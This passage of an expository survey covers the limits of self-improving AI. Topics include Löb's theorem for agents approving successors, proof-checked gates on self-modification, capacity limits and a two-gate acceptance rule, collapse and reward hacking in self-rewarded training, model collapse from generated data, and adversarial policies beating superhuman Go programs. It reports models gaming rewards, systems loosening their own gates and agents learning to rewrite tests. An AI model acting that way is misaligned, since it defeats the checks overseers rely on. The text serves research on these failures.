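A rewrite is especially hard to justify if the new version will also act on proofs. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, within some theory T, that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. The agent can prove the following:

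*If the successor takes an action, then T proves that the action is safe.*

To approve the successor, it needs a slightly different statement:

*If the successor takes an action, then the action is safe.*

The gap between them is the assumption that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem (1955) applies to any theory that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. If T is such a theory and proves "if T proves P, then P" for some statement P, then T also proves P.

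Now let P be "0 = 1". If T could prove that all its theorems were true, it would prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore can't prove, in general, that a successor using the same theory will prove only truths.

The successor may still be safe. The agent could prove each action safe before the successor takes it, but then there would be little point in building a successor that can find actions the agent can't. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) presents work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on this problem of how an agent can reason reliably about more intelligent future versions of itself. Limited computing power doesn't remove the difficulty, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for proofs of limited length.

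The obstacle doesn't contradict Schmidhuber's theorem, which covers only rewrites that the machine has proved useful. Schmidhuber argues that one such proof also covers every later self-change that the rewrite affects. That is true if the proof exists, but Löb's theorem is a reason to expect that it often won't exist when the rewrite replaces the proof searcher with another that relies on the same axioms.

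### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest way around this problem is to give the successor a weaker theory, because a theory can often prove that everything a weaker one proves is true. Each generation can then prove less than the one before. An agent that starts with 100 levels of theory can approve at most 100 generations this way, and the last generation can't approve a successor of the same kind.

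In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) looked for agents that could keep approving successors very similar to themselves, like a pattern of repeating tiles. One of their techniques leaves the number of levels unspecified and lowers it by one each generation, so that parent and successor can otherwise use the same reasoning. They showed that agents can avoid the obstacle by technical means, but concluded that this solved only part of the puzzle. Later attempts include the 2018 post *Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard*, in LessWrong's *tiling agents* collection.

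Another approach is to replace certainty with probability. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this result to sketch conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to modify itself.

The simplest result from Demski and colleagues concerns an agent that chooses its response to every possible observation in a single calculation. They assume that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, not on how it produces that behaviour. For every plan that includes self-modification, there is then a plan without it that leads to the same behaviour and the same utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because the single calculation fixes every response, so no earlier version of the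 agent has to trust a later one.

They also prove a result for an agent that makes one decision at a time without knowing its later choices, but this result requires much stronger assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one response, and the agent must estimate the value of its best future choice as well as if it already knew that choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what it is. They expect that even the improved theorems they hope for would still be "woefully unrealistic".

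An agent that doesn't strictly prefer to change might still change when it is indifferent. More importantly, stability is only desirable if the agent starts with acceptable goals, because an agent with bad goals and no reason to change them would meet the same conditions.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

A developer could test each new version from outside instead of relying on the agent's trust in its successor. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, limits such tests. If some programs have a particular property of behaviour and others lack it, no program can always correctly determine which of all possible programs have it.

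To see why, suppose a tester could always determine whether a program would ever delete a customer database. For any program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q in a simulation, where it can't touch the database, and deletes the database if Q finishes. Testing the new program would therefore determine whether Q ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every Q, so the tester can't exist.

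But a gate can be useful without classifying every program. It can admit a new version only if that version comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Such a gate will reject some harmless programs, but it won't admit a harmful one as long as the proof checker works and the specification is right.

Restricting what programs can do makes proofs easier. If every loop has a fixed limit, the program always finishes, and a checker can in principle test every case if the set of inputs is finite. Schmidhuber notes that the infinite domains in Rice's theorem don't matter to a machine that will encounter a limited number of events in its lifetime. There can still be too many cases to check in practice, since 1,000 bits of memory have about 10³⁰¹ possible states.

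Amin built a small working example of such a gate. It controls changes to an interpreter, which is a program that runs other programs. In the interpreter's language, "(+ 1 2)" gives 3. One proposed change makes a number at the start of an expression multiply the numbers after it, so that "(2 3 4)" gives 24. The gate accepts this change because it comes with a proof, checked by the proof checker Lean, that it preserves the interpreter's existing behaviour. Another proposed change would double every numerical result, so that "(+ 1 2)" would give 6. The gate rejects it because no valid proof exists.

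The example shows that properties of a self-modifying program can be proved. The guarantee holds after any number of changes, because the gate admits only those that preserve the original behaviour. The gate's rules can also change, but only through another gate one level up. But preserving old behaviour wouldn't by itself stop a change that added a harmful new command. Extending the method to an agent that sends emails would require a formal definition of a harmful email.

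### When a self-modifying system can still learn

Proving properties of individual programs is one way to control self-modification. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) instead examines whether a system that keeps changing itself can still learn reliably from examples.

Their answer depends on capacity, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. They use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label "yes" or "no" in every possible combination. For example, suppose each rule in a family answers "yes" above some cut-off and "no" below it. These rules can give a single point either label, but they can't label the lower of two points "yes" and the higher one "no", so the family's capacity is 1.

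The standard learning guarantee is that, for any margin of error and any level of confidence below 100%, some fixed number of examples is enough for the learner to choose, with that confidence, a model whose accuracy is within that margin of the best in its family. The same number must work for every possible distribution of the data, so such guarantees are called distribution-free.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that the guarantee still holds after the system modifies itself if and only if the combined family of all the models it can reach has finite capacity. Limiting the capacity of each version separately isn't enough. A family with one rule has zero capacity, but a system that can swap that rule for any other may be able to reach every possible rule, and the combined family of those rules can have infinite capacity.

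Both halves of the proof apply classical results to the combined family. If its capacity is finite, the usual learning guarantee covers every model in it. If its capacity is infinite, for any number of examples m there are 2m points that the family can label in every possible way. If the labels are random, a learner that has seen m of these points has no information about the labels of the rest and gets half of those wrong on average, for an overall error of at least 25%. So no fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution.

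The result rests on these assumptions:

- The examples are independent draws from one distribution that doesn't change.
- The examples used for training are independent of those used for validation, which means checking the trained model.
- The error on each example has a fixed maximum. The main theorem simply counts answers as right or wrong.
- The system changes one kind of component at a time, or the limit covers everything that combined changes can reach.
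- The system runs on a general-purpose computer in the theoretical sense, without a fixed limit on memory.
- The theorem counts examples and ignores computing time.

The assumption that examples are independent is the least realistic one for agents. An agent's actions affect what it sees next, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face also read one another's messages. Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that dependent data would need different proofs.

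The memory assumption also matters. A computer with n bits of memory can store at most 2ⁿ different models, and a family of that size has a capacity of at most n, so a machine with fixed memory can never reach infinite capacity. But one gigabyte allows a capacity of up to eight billion, and that limit is too high to help a system with only 10,000 examples. In practice, the size of the capacity relative to the amount of data is what matters.

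### The polynomial example

Wang, Dorchen and Jin illustrate this with a system that labels points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 separates the labels at a single point, and each extra degree allows one more such point. A polynomial of degree d can give any combination of labels to d + 1 points, so the capacity is d + 1.

The system may raise the degree by one whenever this increases its utility on the evidence it has. A higher degree can't make the best fit to those examples worse, because all the earlier polynomials are still available. The measured fit therefore can't be used to detect that the system is becoming too flexible.

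With m examples, the possible shortfall from the best model in the family is on the order of √((d+1)/m), ignoring constants and logarithms. For 10,000 examples, this gives:

| Degree | Capacity | Possible extra error |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | about 0.03 |
| 99 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 999 | 1,000 | about 0.32 |
| 9,999 | 10,000 | 1, so no guarantee |

At degree 9,999, the system can fit 10,000 distinct points perfectly even if their labels are random, so a perfect score is no evidence of how it will label new points. The system would need about a million examples to bring the figure for degree 999 back down to 0.03.

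Learning can still succeed without the guarantee. Wang, Dorchen and Jin point out that modern neural networks often do far better than such worst-case limits predict. A weaker guarantee is also possible without a permanent cap on the degree. If the system raises the degree slowly enough as new data arrive, it can eventually learn a rule of any finite degree, although nobody can say in advance how many examples it will need.

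Not every self-modifying system grows in capacity without limit. The proof of unlimited growth applies to a system whose utility directly rewards extra capacity. If utility depends only on how well the system fits a fixed set of examples, and each change must increase utility, growth stops once the fit is perfect. By then, though, the system may already have grown too large for the guarantee to be useful.

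### The two-gate rule

To keep capacity under control, Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose accepting a change only if it passes two gates:

- **Validation:** the error on the validation examples must fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is a limit on how far the measured error is likely to be from the true error, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting.
- **Capacity:** the new models must belong to a family that people fixed beforehand, whose total capacity is at most K.

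The threshold includes 2ε because the old model may look up to ε worse on the validation examples than it really is, while the new one may look up to ε better. If the measured improvement is at least 2ε + τ, the real improvement is at least τ. With high probability, this holds for every accepted change at once, and the final model is close to the best in its own family. The system can use the same validation examples repeatedly, provided that nobody chose the family or the thresholds by looking at those examples.

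The rule is strict. With a capacity of 10 and 10,000 validation examples, ε is about 0.03 if we again ignore constants and logarithms. If τ is 0.01, each change must reduce the measured error by about 7 percentage points, so a system that starts with 20% error can make at most two changes. With a million validation examples, the threshold falls to about 1.6 points and the maximum rises to 12 changes.

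The rule also needs a reliable limit on capacity, which is easy to calculate for polynomials but not for a coding agent. Changing the learning rate while keeping the same family of models does not change capacity. Adding a memory, a planner or more layers may change it, and additions that look harmless can interact. Wang, Dorchen and Jin consider it a central open problem to find capacity estimates that remain valid when a system combines such changes.

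If the system can edit the gates, it might loosen them to gain utility, so the guarantee no longer holds. People can put the gates beyond the system's reach or require every change to them to preserve the same cap. But whatever enforces that requirement then needs protection too. Wang, Dorchen and Jin say they haven't solved this regress.

### From "able to learn" to "safe"

In a position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, the same three researchers (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) argue more broadly that a self-modifying agent must remain "teachable", meaning that it can still absorb human corrections after any change it is allowed to make. In their view, a safe agent must also behave acceptably now.

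Their concern is reasonable, because a safety test of the current version doesn't show whether people will be able to correct later ones. But the capacity theorem supports much less of the argument than the paper suggests. Suppose an agent reduces itself to a single model that it can never alter. Its family of possible models then has zero capacity, so the agent meets the theorem's condition, and its only model is the best in the family, even though no correction can affect it.

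The position paper notes that an agent might discard the ability to represent ideas such as consent or deception. An upper limit on capacity can't prevent this, so the paper also proposes a minimum level of responsiveness to correction. That minimum is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, and nobody has yet proved a comparable guarantee for it.

An agent that can learn may learn the wrong thing. The theorem concerns accuracy on whatever labels the system receives. If those labels reward rewriting the tests, a good learner will quickly learn to rewrite them. An agent that readily accepts correction may also accept it from an attacker. Even a correct lesson can come too late, after the agent has sent a damaging email or destroyed the only copy of a database.

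The paper's small experiment adds little support. It compares a model that stopped training when the total size of its training steps reached a fixed limit with one that continued to 2.4 times that limit. Both then received the same correction. Accuracy on new correction data rose by 0.50 percentage points in the model that stopped and 0.44 points in the one that continued, a difference much smaller than the reported spreads of 0.39 and 0.33 points. The experiment also kept the family of models fixed, so it didn't test what happens when capacity grows.

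The paper's most useful proposal is a practical test to run after an agent modifies itself. Testers would give the agent a fixed set of corrections and measure whether its behaviour changes in new cases as well as in the corrected ones. Ordinary safety tests don't measure this. Testers could use a copy to avoid damaging the working system, but they would have to repeat the test after later changes, and the agent must not be able to choose which copy they test.

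## Experiments with models trained on their own judgement

The capacity theorem assumes that a self-modifying system has a source of labels. In self-training, the model produces the labels itself. Researchers have tested self-training mostly on mathematics problems, because they can withhold the true answers during training and use them afterwards to check what the model learned.

### Rewards without labels

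Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and answers 12 in five attempts, 15 in two and 9 in one. Majority-vote training gives one point to each attempt that produced the answer 12 and nothing to the others. Despite the name, the winning answer only has to be the most common one. Other methods reward confidence, calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote.

Both methods assume that agreement or confidence usually indicates a correct answer. This is reasonable when the model's mistakes vary between attempts, because a problem has many wrong answers and usually only one right one. The assumption fails when the model makes the same mistake every time.

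He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five such rewards in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). They call the five rewards intrinsic, as opposed to rewards from outside the model, such as the result of running a program.

### How a majority vote changes a model

Let p be the share of attempts that end in the majority answer, and q the share after an update. A common training objective adds up the expected reward, which here is simply q, and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the current model:

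q − β[q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

The bracket is the divergence between the new and old shares, and β sets how heavily it counts. The objective is highest where its derivative with respect to q is zero, which gives

ln[q/(1 − q)] = ln[p/(1 − p)] + 1/β

A fully optimised step therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Solving for q gives

q = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

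The other answers shrink in proportion. With p = 0.4 and β = 1, the shares change as follows:

| Fully optimised steps | Majority answer | A rival answer that starts at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

The formula doesn't depend on which answer is true, so accuracy on this problem rises from 40% to 93% if the majority answer is right and falls from 30% to 3% if the rival answer is right.

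He and colleagues prove that the majority's share converges to 1, under these assumptions:

- The most common answer among the attempts is the same in every round. This is likely with many attempts, but with eight, chance can change the winner.
- Every update makes real progress. The proof needs each one to cover at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the fully optimised step.
- The penalty in each round applies to movement from the current model. If it applied to movement from the original model, the share in the example would stop at 0.64.
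- Training on other problems doesn't interfere.

If every step is fully optimised, the remaining gap eventually shrinks to e^(−1/β) times its previous size each round. Real updates are smaller but go in the same direction. When He and colleagues trained a model on four problems with 1,024 attempts per round, the most common answer to each problem started with a share of 7% to 15% and passed 98% within 50 steps.

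The main experiments used no penalty, so the theorem describes the tendency of those runs but not their speed. Adding a penalty with β = 0.005 delayed the decline by only about 40 steps. This is unsurprising because, under the formula, a single fully optimised step with such a small β can multiply the odds by e²⁰⁰.

Collecting more votes doesn't help if the model's most likely answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case with two possible answers. If each attempt is right 60% of the time, a vote among nine attempts picks the wrong answer about 27% of the time, and a vote among 101 only about 2%. If each attempt is right 40% of the time, those figures become 73% and 98%. A large, decisive vote looks equally convincing in both cases, so in general telling them apart requires outside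 information.

### The rise and fall of self-rewarded training

For the main comparison, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a pre-trained model with 1.7 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. In one run they rewarded the majority answer among eight attempts, and in another they rewarded the true answer. They tested both resulting models on three sets of competition problems, with 32 attempts at each problem.

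At first, the majority-vote run matched or beat the run with true answers. Then its test scores fell while its reward kept rising, which is reward hacking even by the strict definition.

The researchers tried different batch sizes, penalties, numbers of attempts and degrees of randomness in the model's answers. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. With 32 attempts per problem, the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16, within 220. With eight or fewer, it stayed stable for a full pass through the problems. A vote over more attempts more reliably identifies the answer the model gives most often, so training probably strengthens that answer faster. Even when the researchers combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes.

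He and colleagues conclude that collapse is a fundamental limit and not an engineering problem. Their evidence that models tend to collapse is strong, but "inevitable" slightly overstates it. One model that had already learned from worked solutions still received correct rewards more than 80% of the time at the end of its run, though that might have changed in a longer run.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports the same rise and fall. In its experiments, the accuracy of the majority labels declined steadily before performance dropped sharply, and training stabilised when the researchers removed the wrong labels. This is good evidence that wrong labels cause the collapse, but removing them isn't a remedy, because it requires knowing the true answers.

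The same difficulty affects monitoring, because in a run without labels the reward rises whether the model is improving or collapsing. He and colleagues suggest using the number of steps before collapse to predict how well a model would learn from true answers, and the predictions were good across seven models. They describe this as a test that needs no true answers, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match the correct ones, which can't be calculated without those answers.

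### Five rewards and how they failed

The five rewards failed in different ways. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

| Reward | What scores highly | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from an even spread | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole response | Responses became too short |
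| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about each next token, on average | Responses became repetitive |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability for the tokens written | Responses became repetitive |

The probability reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so every extra token lowers the score. If each token has a probability of 90%, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003. A model can therefore raise its score by leaving out its reasoning steps.

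The two entropy rewards use averages, which removes the penalty for length but lets a model improve its average by adding repeated text, because repetition is easy to predict. Self-certainty was the most stable of the five rewards when the researchers changed the settings, but it brought little improvement.

He and colleagues then trained the model on single problems to see whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes. They ran 25 such experiments, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward instead of a majority vote. In 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's first preference, right or wrong. In the other three, the model's answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. The result depended mainly on whether the attempt with the highest reward was usually correct.

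### Why wrong votes can still help

Training a model on its own majority vote can make its single attempts more accurate than the original model's majority vote. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on 30 competition problems was then right in 68% of its single attempts. Before training, a vote among 1,024 attempts was right 51% of the time. If training had only made the model give its most common answer to each problem more often, its single attempts could not have been more accurate than the original vote, so training on some problems must have helped with others.

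In a more extreme test, the researchers trained the model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, none of its majority answers was right, yet its scores on two other sets of competition problems had improved. The researchers also trained it on six single problems where the highest-rewarded attempt was mostly wrong, and its answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. This result is weaker evidence, because the model's answers to the same two problems had also become right when it trained on them directly.

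*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for why a wrong label does little damage unless many wrong labels push the model's weights in the same direction. A training step combines the updates from a whole batch of problems and applies the total to weights that all the problems share. In the paper's measurements, a problem's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to that problem.

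The argument depends on how quickly the pushes add up. If 100 problems each contribute a push of size 1 in a shared direction, the total is 100. If their directions are unrelated, the total is typically about 10, the square root of 100. With a large enough batch, a shared useful signal outweighs unrelated errors, however common the errors are.

Wilson and colleagues compared the weight updates that different labels would produce in five models. On average, majority votes and true answers pushed the weights in the same direction, within the margin of error. Randomly reversing 20% of the true labels did not change the direction. But when they chose which 20% to reverse by the length of the response, the match with the correct direction fell from 1 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 means unrelated. Krestnikov similarly found that in next-word prediction, scattered errors partly cancelled out, but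 errors that followed a consistent false rule did not.

Even so, majority-vote training improved accuracy less than training on true answers did. After 20 steps, majority-vote training had raised the accuracy of a vote among 64 attempts from 74.7% to 77.2% on a standard set of 500 problems, while training on true answers had raised it to 84.5%. The experiment was also too short to show whether the errors would continue to cancel out over hundreds of steps.

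### Why small training sets are safer

The number of training problems has a large effect on whether a model collapses. He et al. trained models on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each time. Training was stable on sets of up to 128 problems and led to reward hacking on sets of 512 or more. For sets of 32 and 512, the result was the same in three runs with different random choices.

The researchers think that training on a small set of problems changes the model only locally, so it memorises a few answers and keeps its general abilities. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the model had moved about half as far from its starting point as it had with 512 problems. They therefore recommend self-rewarded training for adapting a model to a small set of test problems. In one such run, with 40 problems, scores improved on both those problems and a separate set, without a collapse. However,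 they measured only mathematical performance, and self-training can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a more detailed mechanism. Some weights affect the answers to all problems in the same way, for example by favouring short answers or a particular number. Every problem in every batch updates these weights, while weights that matter for only one problem are updated only when it comes up. With more problems, each answer takes longer to settle, so the shared tendency has more time to grow. In the worst case, the model gives the same answer to every problem.

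The design of He and colleagues' experiment fits this account. Each run used batches of 32 problems for 600 steps, or 19,200 visits to problems. The model therefore saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set, about 38 times in the set of 512, and little more than once in the largest.

In Ding's simplified model, collapse begins at roughly

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

problems, where λ is how strongly the problems are linked through shared weights, δ is the size of the chance imbalance that starts the drift, and G is larger when the model is less sure of its answers at the start. Doubling λ cuts the safe number of problems to about a quarter. In experiments with a small neural network, removing the shared tendency prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse again.

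The formula can't yet provide a safety limit for real training. When Ding used the theory to predict which runs of the small network would collapse, the predictions were right no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse. The formula is compatible with Wilson and colleagues' explanation, since errors that nearly cancel out at each step can still have a small shared part. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues measured, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

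Developers can also reward variety. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, gave a model a bonus for rare answers during majority-vote training. The bonus prevented collapse and kept more correct answers among the model's attempts, but made its single attempts less accurate. Hwang and Hwang also proved, for a simplified model, that rewarding variety in a way that treats all answers alike never changes their ranking. This can keep a correct minority answer available for someone to find, but can't make it the most common answer.

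Other methods discount votes with weak agreement or intervene when a previously common answer starts to disappear. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), these safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers and gives no independent guarantee that they are correct.

### Unsupervised elicitation

A model may know more than its ordinary answers reveal. Unsupervised elicitation tries to bring out that knowledge without labels from people. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pre-trained model label a whole set of examples so that the labels fit together. They score a set of labels by

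U = αP − I

Here P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two. For example, labelling two different answers to the same sum as correct would be a contradiction. Without I, the model could sometimes score highly by giving every example the same label.

Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the method searches step by step:

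1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model finds most likely, given the labels so far.
3. Repair any contradictions.
4. Keep the change if it raises U. Otherwise, usually reject it, and become stricter as the search goes on.

The search can return to earlier examples and correct their labels. Wen and colleagues then trained models on the finished labels and compared them with models trained on labels from other sources.

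| Task | Labels used for comparison | Accuracy with those labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems | True | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Judging answers to questions that invite misconceptions | True | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | One person's judgement per example | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | True | 80.5% | 79.7% |

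People got only about 60% on the last task, so the method brought out an ability that human labels would have missed. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the assistant scored as well as a version trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. The scores came from another Anthropic model, so they don't show directly that people would have liked the two assistants equally.

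These results look much better than those of repeated majority voting. One likely reason is that the labelling model stays fixed during the search and produces one set of labels, whereas in majority-vote training each new version of the model determines the next round of rewards.

The method works only if the concept people want is already prominent in the model. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun but told the model only to choose the better poem, and the model did no better than guessing. People also have to describe the task, provide the rules about contradictions and check that the model has interpreted the concept as they meant it.

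Real data can create further problems. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several elicitation methods under three harder conditions:

- **A more prominent feature than truth.** When political statements had both a factual rating and a political leaning, most methods picked up the leaning even when the instructions asked about facts.
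- **Unbalanced examples.** In a test of detecting malicious computer commands, 99% or even 100% of the training examples could be harmless.
- **Questions without a definite answer.** The researchers mixed mathematics with political value judgements, on which a good method should report low confidence.

No method performed reliably under any of these conditions, and combining methods helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues replaced Wen and colleagues' full search with a procedure that needs less computation and had produced similarly accurate labels in earlier work. The results are still worrying for unattended use, because someone looking for rare attacks in unlabelled records would probably face at least the first two conditions.

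A theory of why such methods work leads to a similar conclusion. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats coherence as a preference for labels that are simple to describe, given what the pre-trained model has learned. It argues that, of the available starting points, a pre-trained model gives the best worst-case guarantee for learning from a few true labels. That guarantee only compares starting points, so it doesn't ensure that coherent labels are true. If a model has misunderstood a concept, its labels can be consistently wrong.

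### Training on generated data

"Model collapse" usually refers to a different process, in which each new model learns from text or images that earlier models generated. This process can go wrong even when nobody rewards agreement. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) traces the term to 2023, and a 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) uses that paper's set-up, in which the first model learns from real data and each later one from its predecessor's output. Information about the real data gradually disappears.

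Rare items are especially likely to be lost. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of the original text, and a simple model that copies word frequencies generates 1,000 words to train the next model. The chance that the rare word is missing is about 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If it is, no later model in the chain can learn it. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) proves for a simplified language model that total collapse is unavoidable when all later training data are model-generated.

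The main reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), came within a year and found that collapse does not occur if developers keep the real data and add the generated data to it. A simple example shows why. Suppose each generation estimates an average from n observations, and let v be the variance, or expected squared error, of an estimate from n real observations.

If each generation uses only n new observations generated from the previous estimate, every generation adds another v, so the variance after G generations is G·v. If developers keep all the data, the new observations make up only 1/k of the total in generation k. Their error then counts for 1/k, and it adds v/k² to the variance. The total is

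v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/G²)

which never exceeds π²/6 times v, or about 1.64v. After 20 generations, the variance is 20v with replacement and 1.60v with accumulation. The error stays limited even though the real share of the data falls to 1/G, which approaches zero.

Even when the error stays limited, accumulated data can be worse than the original data alone. In the example, they are up to 64% worse, measured by variance. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise notes that accumulating too much generated data can produce a worse model than training only on real data. The conclusion also depends on what "collapse" means. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* uses the word for errors that grow without limit, but lists other meanings, including a model that produces only a few kinds of output. Preventing unlimited error doesn't ensure that a model keeps every rare word or minority view.

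The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes collapse as inevitable when training uses only generated data, and its remedies include keeping real data and maintaining a high enough share of it. The safe share depends on the model, the quality of the generated data and how much loss is acceptable.

Models trained on text from the internet also learn from other models' output. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) tested whether using several source models reduces the damage. It did slightly when all the training data were generated, but made no clear difference when half the data were real. The share of generated data mattered much more than the number of source models. Developers can control that share only if they can tell generated text from real text, which is easier with an archive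 from before chatbots than with text about recent events.

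## Experiments in which an automatic checker replaces the human

When a model supplies its own labels, the labels change as the model changes. A checker outside the model applies the same rule throughout training, and a program that fails a software test fails it however confident the model is. But any flaw in the checker also persists throughout training, which gives the model many chances to learn to exploit it.

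### Why checking can be easier than producing

A small, simple program can supervise a far more capable system on problems whose answers are much easier to check than to find. Suppose someone has 60 numbers and wants a selection of them that adds up to exactly one million. Trying every selection could take 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, attempts, while checking one selection takes at most 59 additions. Faster searches exist, but for many problems of this kind, no known method finds answers nearly as fast as a simple program can check them.

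Mathematical proofs also take far less time to check than to write. Hundreds of people spent years writing the mathematics library for Lean, the proof checker in Amin's example. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of Lean's newer checkers can check the whole library in about 100 seconds.

Checking an answer isn't always easier than finding one, though. Adding up the legs of a delivery route confirms that it is under 100 miles, but confirming that no shorter route exists may be as hard as finding the best one. For some work, such as writing a tactful email to an angry customer, nobody can define success in a form that a program can test.

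### AlphaZero and self-play

Board games have almost perfect checkers, because the rules settle which moves are legal and who has won. AlphaZero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. Its neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Training repeats four steps:

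1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, guided by the network, and picks a move that the search favours.
2. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual result.
4. The new network guides the next games.

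AlphaZero's search looks ahead, so it usually chooses better moves than the network would alone. The network learns to imitate those choices, and a search using the improved network can then find even better moves. The network's estimates of who will win are trained on the final results of games, which its confidence can't change. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

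### What game theory promises

Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In any finite game of this kind, each player has a strategy that guarantees at least a certain average result against every opponent, which game theorists call unexploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, the unexploitable strategy is to choose among the three options at random with equal probability, which breaks even on average against any opponent.

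Some forms of self-play provably converge to such a strategy. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player repeatedly picks the best response to the average of the opponent's past play. In rock-paper-scissors, each move's share of a player's choices approaches one third. But a player who responds only to the opponent's latest choice cycles through rock, paper and scissors forever. Each new version beats the previous one but is just as easy to exploit.

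The proof requires exact best responses and an average over all past play, and AlphaZero has neither. It plays against recent versions of itself, its search is approximate, and its network has to generalise from a tiny sample of the roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions in Go. The theorem therefore applies to an idealised version of AlphaZero and guarantees nothing about the program itself. Some researchers had still hoped that cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors would matter less among very strong players of real games.

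### How weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested that hope in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They used KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

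An adversarial Go program won more than 97% of its games against the Go program KataGo, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to outplay any human, but it loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into leaving a large ring-shaped group of stones open to capture, a threat that a human novice can learn to avoid. Human experts have since used the same trick to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

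Deeper search helped KataGo only a little. When it examined ten million positions per move, it still lost 72% of its games. AlphaZero's design has the same problem. Another team trained an adversary against a replica of AlphaZero, and the adversary won 90% of games when the replica's search was switched off and 65% when the replica used a modest search.

KataGo fell far short of the theoretical promise. An unexploitable player wins at least half its games in the long run, if the players take turns to move first and draws are excluded. KataGo won fewer than 3% of these games, although it can beat the best human professionals. A record against strong opponents measures average performance against people who are trying to play well, so it puts no limit on how badly a system can do against someone who is searching for its weaknesses.

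### Attempts to repair the Go programs

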